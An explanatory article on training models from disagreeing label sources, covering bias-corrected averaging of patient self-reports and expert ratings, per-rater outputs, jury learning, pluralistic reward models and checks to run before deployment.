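The weighted average is the best guess for a single patient, but it keeps 0.8 points of the expert's 1-point bias. A model trained on thousands of patients behaves more like the bottom row, so training on self-reports alone would work much better for this group. For everyone else, the weighted average has an error of 0.8/n, which is lower than either source's, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the bias in this group.

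Precision weights ignore bias. If the developer knew about the 1-point bias, the best weight for the expert when estimating the average of n patients in this group would be 4/(n + 5), which is 0.67 for one patient and 0.04 for 100. But a developer who knows the bias can remove it. Suppose 100 members of the group have both labels. The average gap between the labels estimates the bias with a squared error of (1 + 4)/100, or 0.05. If the developer adds that gap to the expert's rating of a new patient and then averages the two sources with precision weights, the squared error falls from 1.44 to 0.83. So it is better to correct the bias before averaging, as long as the self-reports are unbiased.

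Averaging helps most when the sources make different mistakes. In the knee MRI analysis, Kooklan combined labels taken from radiologists' written reports with an image model's predictions, so neither source was a patient's self-report. The radiologists' reports were better for torn ligaments, which radiologists nearly always mention, and the image model was better for excess fluid. Measured against the specialists' labels, the reports had an average AUC of 0.892, the image model 0.896 and an equal mixture of the two 0.927.

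The better labels did not clearly produce a better model. On the competition's hidden test, a network trained on the mixture scored 0.872, while the same kind of network trained on the report labels alone scored 0.877. Kooklan trained each only once, so a difference that small could be chance. The mixture scored higher in earlier tests on held-out scans (0.876 against 0.857), but the two networks used different versions of the code, and the image model that supplied half of each mixed label may have learned from some of those scans. Developers therefore need to test the finished model, not only the labels, on cases that neither source's model has learned from.

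### Correcting many expert labels with a few self-reports

Expert labels are often plentiful and self-reports scarce. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, give a loss for this situation. They designed it for cheap labels from an existing model, but the arithmetic is the same for expert labels:

loss = average over all N cases of loss(E) + average over the n cases with both labels of [loss(S) − loss(E)]

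The first part trains on the expert labels. The second part measures how much the loss changes when the self-report replaces the expert label, and applies that change to the whole dataset. If the sources always agree, the second part is zero and the model benefits from all N cases. If the expert labels are worthless, the two expert terms roughly cancel, which leaves the self-reports.

Mixing the labels does not have this effect, because the n self-reports are a small share of the N cases. Suppose 10,000 members of the under-rated group have expert ratings, a random 100 of them also have self-reports, and the developer wants to estimate the group's average pain. If the developer replaces those 100 expert ratings with self-reports and averages all 10,000 labels, the squared error is 0.98. Averaging only the 100 self-reports reduces it to 0.08, with the remaining error due to using 100 people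 to represent 10,000. The corrected estimate has a squared error of 0.05.

The small sample has to resemble the rest. If only the patients who answer emails give self-reports, the correction will reflect how experts misjudge those patients. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, address a version of this problem in language models, where the cheap labels come from an AI judge and the human-rated replies may come from a different model. They give more weight to human-rated replies that are typical of the model being trained. They also warn that adding a few human labels to many AI labels does not generally remove the AI's bias and may reinforce it. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) tests a similar correction on image generators and reports the largest gains where the cheap labels were furthest from human preferences.

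However many expert labels a developer adds, the number of self-reports still limits accuracy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that unbiased corrections of this kind have a minimum error that normally shrinks only as the number of trusted labels grows. In the example, a million expert ratings would leave the error at about 0.05. They propose applying only a share, a, of the correction, which leaves some bias but adds less noise:

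a = B² / (B² + V/n)

B is the bias of the cheap labels, and V is the variance that the cheap labels cannot remove (4.8 in the example). With 100 self-reports and a bias of 1 point, a is 0.95, so nearly all of the correction is worth making. With a bias of 0.1 points, a is only 0.17. Frankel and colleagues estimate these quantities during training and adjust a accordingly. With few human labels, their method did better than earlier corrections, both for reward models and for two ways of training language models directly.

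This trade-off can hurt a small group. If the under-rated group makes up 10% of patients and the expert rates everyone else correctly, the average bias is 0.1 points. A developer who chose *a* for the overall average would remove only 17% of the group's bias. The developer has to estimate the bias within the group, which requires self-reports from enough of its members.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, therefore collect more human ratings from the groups that a language model represents worst. They used GPT-5.2's ratings of offensive comments to estimate the average rating in each of three age groups. Without human correction, the confidence intervals contained the group's average 12% to 53% of the time, depending on the prompt, and only 13% of the time when the model was asked to answer as a member of the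 group. With human correction, the intervals contained the average 95% of the time.

The extra sampling helped much less than the correction. It raised the number of ratings by people aged 50 and over from about 22 to 26, and cut the error for that group from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points. But the average error across the three age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0 points, because the other groups supplied fewer ratings. A developer has to decide whether a better estimate for the worst-served group is worth the higher average error.

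All these corrections make the model agree more with the source the developer trusts, even where that source is wrong. For cases where neither source deserves that trust, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explores how to combine several imperfect measurements without treating any as correct.

### Keeping a separate output for each source

The knee pain network predicted the radiologists' features as an auxiliary task, and its developers chose the λ that gave the most accurate pain predictions. Choosing λ by the total loss would also have rewarded agreement with the radiologists.

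A model with separate outputs can use almost the same loss, but developers keep both predictions after training, one for what the patient would report and one for what the expert would record. If a case has only one label, training skips the other output.

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used this design for doctors who disagreed. 54 eye doctors graded its 126,522 training photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and each doctor saw only some of the images. The model had a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who graded at least 1,000 images, and one shared output for the rest. Three retina specialists supplied the test labels, discussing every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

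| What the network learned | Errors on the test images |
|---|---|
| The doctors' average grade | 23.8% |
| Each doctor's grade, then an equal average of the predictions | 21.9% |
| Each doctor's grade, then an average with learned weights | 20.6% |

Learning the weights is riskier if patients are one of the sources. Guan and colleagues trained the weights to match the grades of whichever doctors had labeled each image, which works if most doctors are roughly right. But if a developer added one output for patients to 30 outputs for doctors, training could give the patients little or no weight because they differ from the majority. It is safer to learn the weights for the doctors only and decide separately how much the patients should count.

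Separate outputs can also reveal problems with a rater. Sudre, Gomez Anson and colleagues (2019), in *Let's agree to disagree*, trained a network to predict how each of six raters would classify small brain lesions, as well as the raters' consensus. An extra loss term penalized differences between the predicted consensus and the average of the six individual predictions. The results suggested that two raters were inconsistent, and both said they had undergone clinical retraining. The consensus predictions improved when those two were excluded. However, the test lesions came from only two patients, and four consistent raters may simply be easier to predict.

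That penalty makes sense when the raters are all trying to answer the same question. A similar penalty on the gap between predicted pain and predicted grade would be a mistake, because it would train the model to shrink the disagreement the developers wanted to keep.

### Jury learning and its successors

A separate output for each rater is practical for 31 outputs but not for thousands of people who each labeled a few comments. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, solved this with a method borrowed from systems that recommend films. They also let the developer choose whose predicted votes count. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) by five people from a pool of 17,280. The method works as follows:

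1. A network learns to predict each person's rating of any comment from the text, the person's identity and the groups they belong to, such as gender, race and political affiliation. People with similar ratings help it make predictions for one another.
2. The developer allocates the seats on a jury, for example six women and six men.
3. The system randomly picks people from the dataset who fit those seats, predicts their ratings of a new comment and averages them.
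4. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median of their averages. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic.

Suppose the network predicts that wheelchair users would rate a joke 2.8 on average and everyone else 0.5. A 12-person jury with no wheelchair users has an average of 0.5, so the joke stays up. Giving wheelchair users two seats raises the average to 0.88, and giving them three raises it to 1.08, which reverses the decision. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change in seats that would reverse a decision, so developers can see how much the result depends on the jury they chose. Developers can also vary the jury by topic, for example by adding women when a comment is about women's rights.

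The network's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary model, which predicts one rating for everybody, was off by 0.90, and a version that was given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Much of what the network learned was therefore about individuals rather than groups. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

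Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyze had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool and changed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary model's decisions. Changes were more common for comments people disagreed about. This is good evidence that the choice of jury matters, but it does not show that the new decisions were better.

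The jurors are also only predictions of real people. They do not discuss a case, and the jury cannot include a group that is missing from the data. Adding a new person is difficult too. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites research in which models with learned profiles of each rater did no better than a text-only model on people outside their training data.

Later models have improved the predictions. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model that matched or outperformed jury learning on every dataset tested and trained about twice as fast. Its clearest advantage was on a safety dataset whose raters often disagreed. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites several studies in which modeling each rater worked better than training on the majority vote.

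Researchers have extended the idea to language models as well. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes two alternatives to a single reward model, which tends to favor the majority: one reward model per group, or one per person. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, builds a jury from personal reward models:

score person n gives a reply = wₙ₁ × V₁ + wₙ₂ × V₂ + … + wₙₖ × Vₖ

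Each V scores one quality of the reply, and the weights w describe how much that person cares about each quality. Developers learn the V scores once from many people's ratings, and then need only a few comparisons from a new person to estimate that person's weights. The language model writes several replies, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, developers can recruit new jurors without retraining everything else.

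Freedman tested this on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral views she had specified by hand. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules picked the same reply in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed the centuries, the rules agreed in one of three cases. So when a jury is divided, whoever chooses the voting rule may also be choosing the reply. The simulation shows how the method works but doesn't test how well it would represent real people. If a new group cares about a quality that none of the V scores measures, no set of weights can express the group's view.

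### Checks before use

A model trained on two sources can look accurate while still being wrong about a group. The following checks apply to all five methods.

1. **Compare the model with each source separately, in every group.** Developers should look at the average gap as well as the accuracy. The table shows the gaps for a model that has perfectly learned the weighted average from the first example. Tested on its own training labels, it appears to have no bias at all.

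| Average gap between the prediction and | Under-rated group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted-average labels | 0 | 0 |
| Expert labels | +0.2 | 0 |
| Self-reports | −0.8 | 0 |

2. **Be suspicious of a change that improves agreement with only one source.** Kooklan's scanner adjustment, for example, raised the AUC against the written reports by 0.003 for every model tested, but against the specialists' labels the change ranged from −0.003 to +0.002.
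3. **Test the model on a third criterion.** For knee pain, this could be how far patients walk in six minutes a year later. Developers can regress that distance on the model's prediction, the self-report and the expert label together. If the prediction still matters, the model has found something that neither source contains. Later surgery would be a poor criterion, because surgeons already rely on the X-ray grade.
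4. **Test it at new sites.** Another team in the knee MRI competition, which Kooklan describes, found that having the same hospitals in the training and test data raised the AUC against the reports by 0.019, with no improvement against the specialists' labels. The new sites therefore need some labels that do not depend on local reporting habits. Developers can also run the absurd-target controls described for the knee network.
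5. **Publish whose judgment the model reproduces.** Users should be able to find out which source each output predicts, how many people from each group supplied labels, how the developers weighted them, and which of Coyne's three roles the raters had. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the makeup of a jury and letting the public try out others. They also warn that a company could use a jury to avoid blame, and argue that it remains responsible for the model's decisions.

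### When to show both predictions

Suppose a model predicts pain and visible joint damage, each from 0 to 10. One patient scores 8 for pain and 2 for damage, and another scores 2 for pain and 8 for damage. Averaging the two scores gives both patients a 5, though the first may need a search for causes of pain that the damage grade misses, and the second may need nothing yet. When the sources measure different things, as they do here, the doctor should see both predictions, with labels such as "pain reported by patients with similar X-rays" and "damage grade a radiologist would give."

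Showing both scores also makes sense when the user has the right to decide how much each should count. A patient considering surgery might care more about pain, while an insurer's rule might depend on the grade. If the developers merged the scores, they would make that decision for the patient and the insurer.

A single prediction is better when both sources are noisy measurements of the same thing, or when software has to act without a person checking each case, as when a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up. Even then, the disagreement can be useful. Gordon and colleagues' system outputs the share of sampled juries that reached each verdict, so a platform could act automatically when 98% of juries agree and send the comment to a human moderator when they split 55% to 45%.
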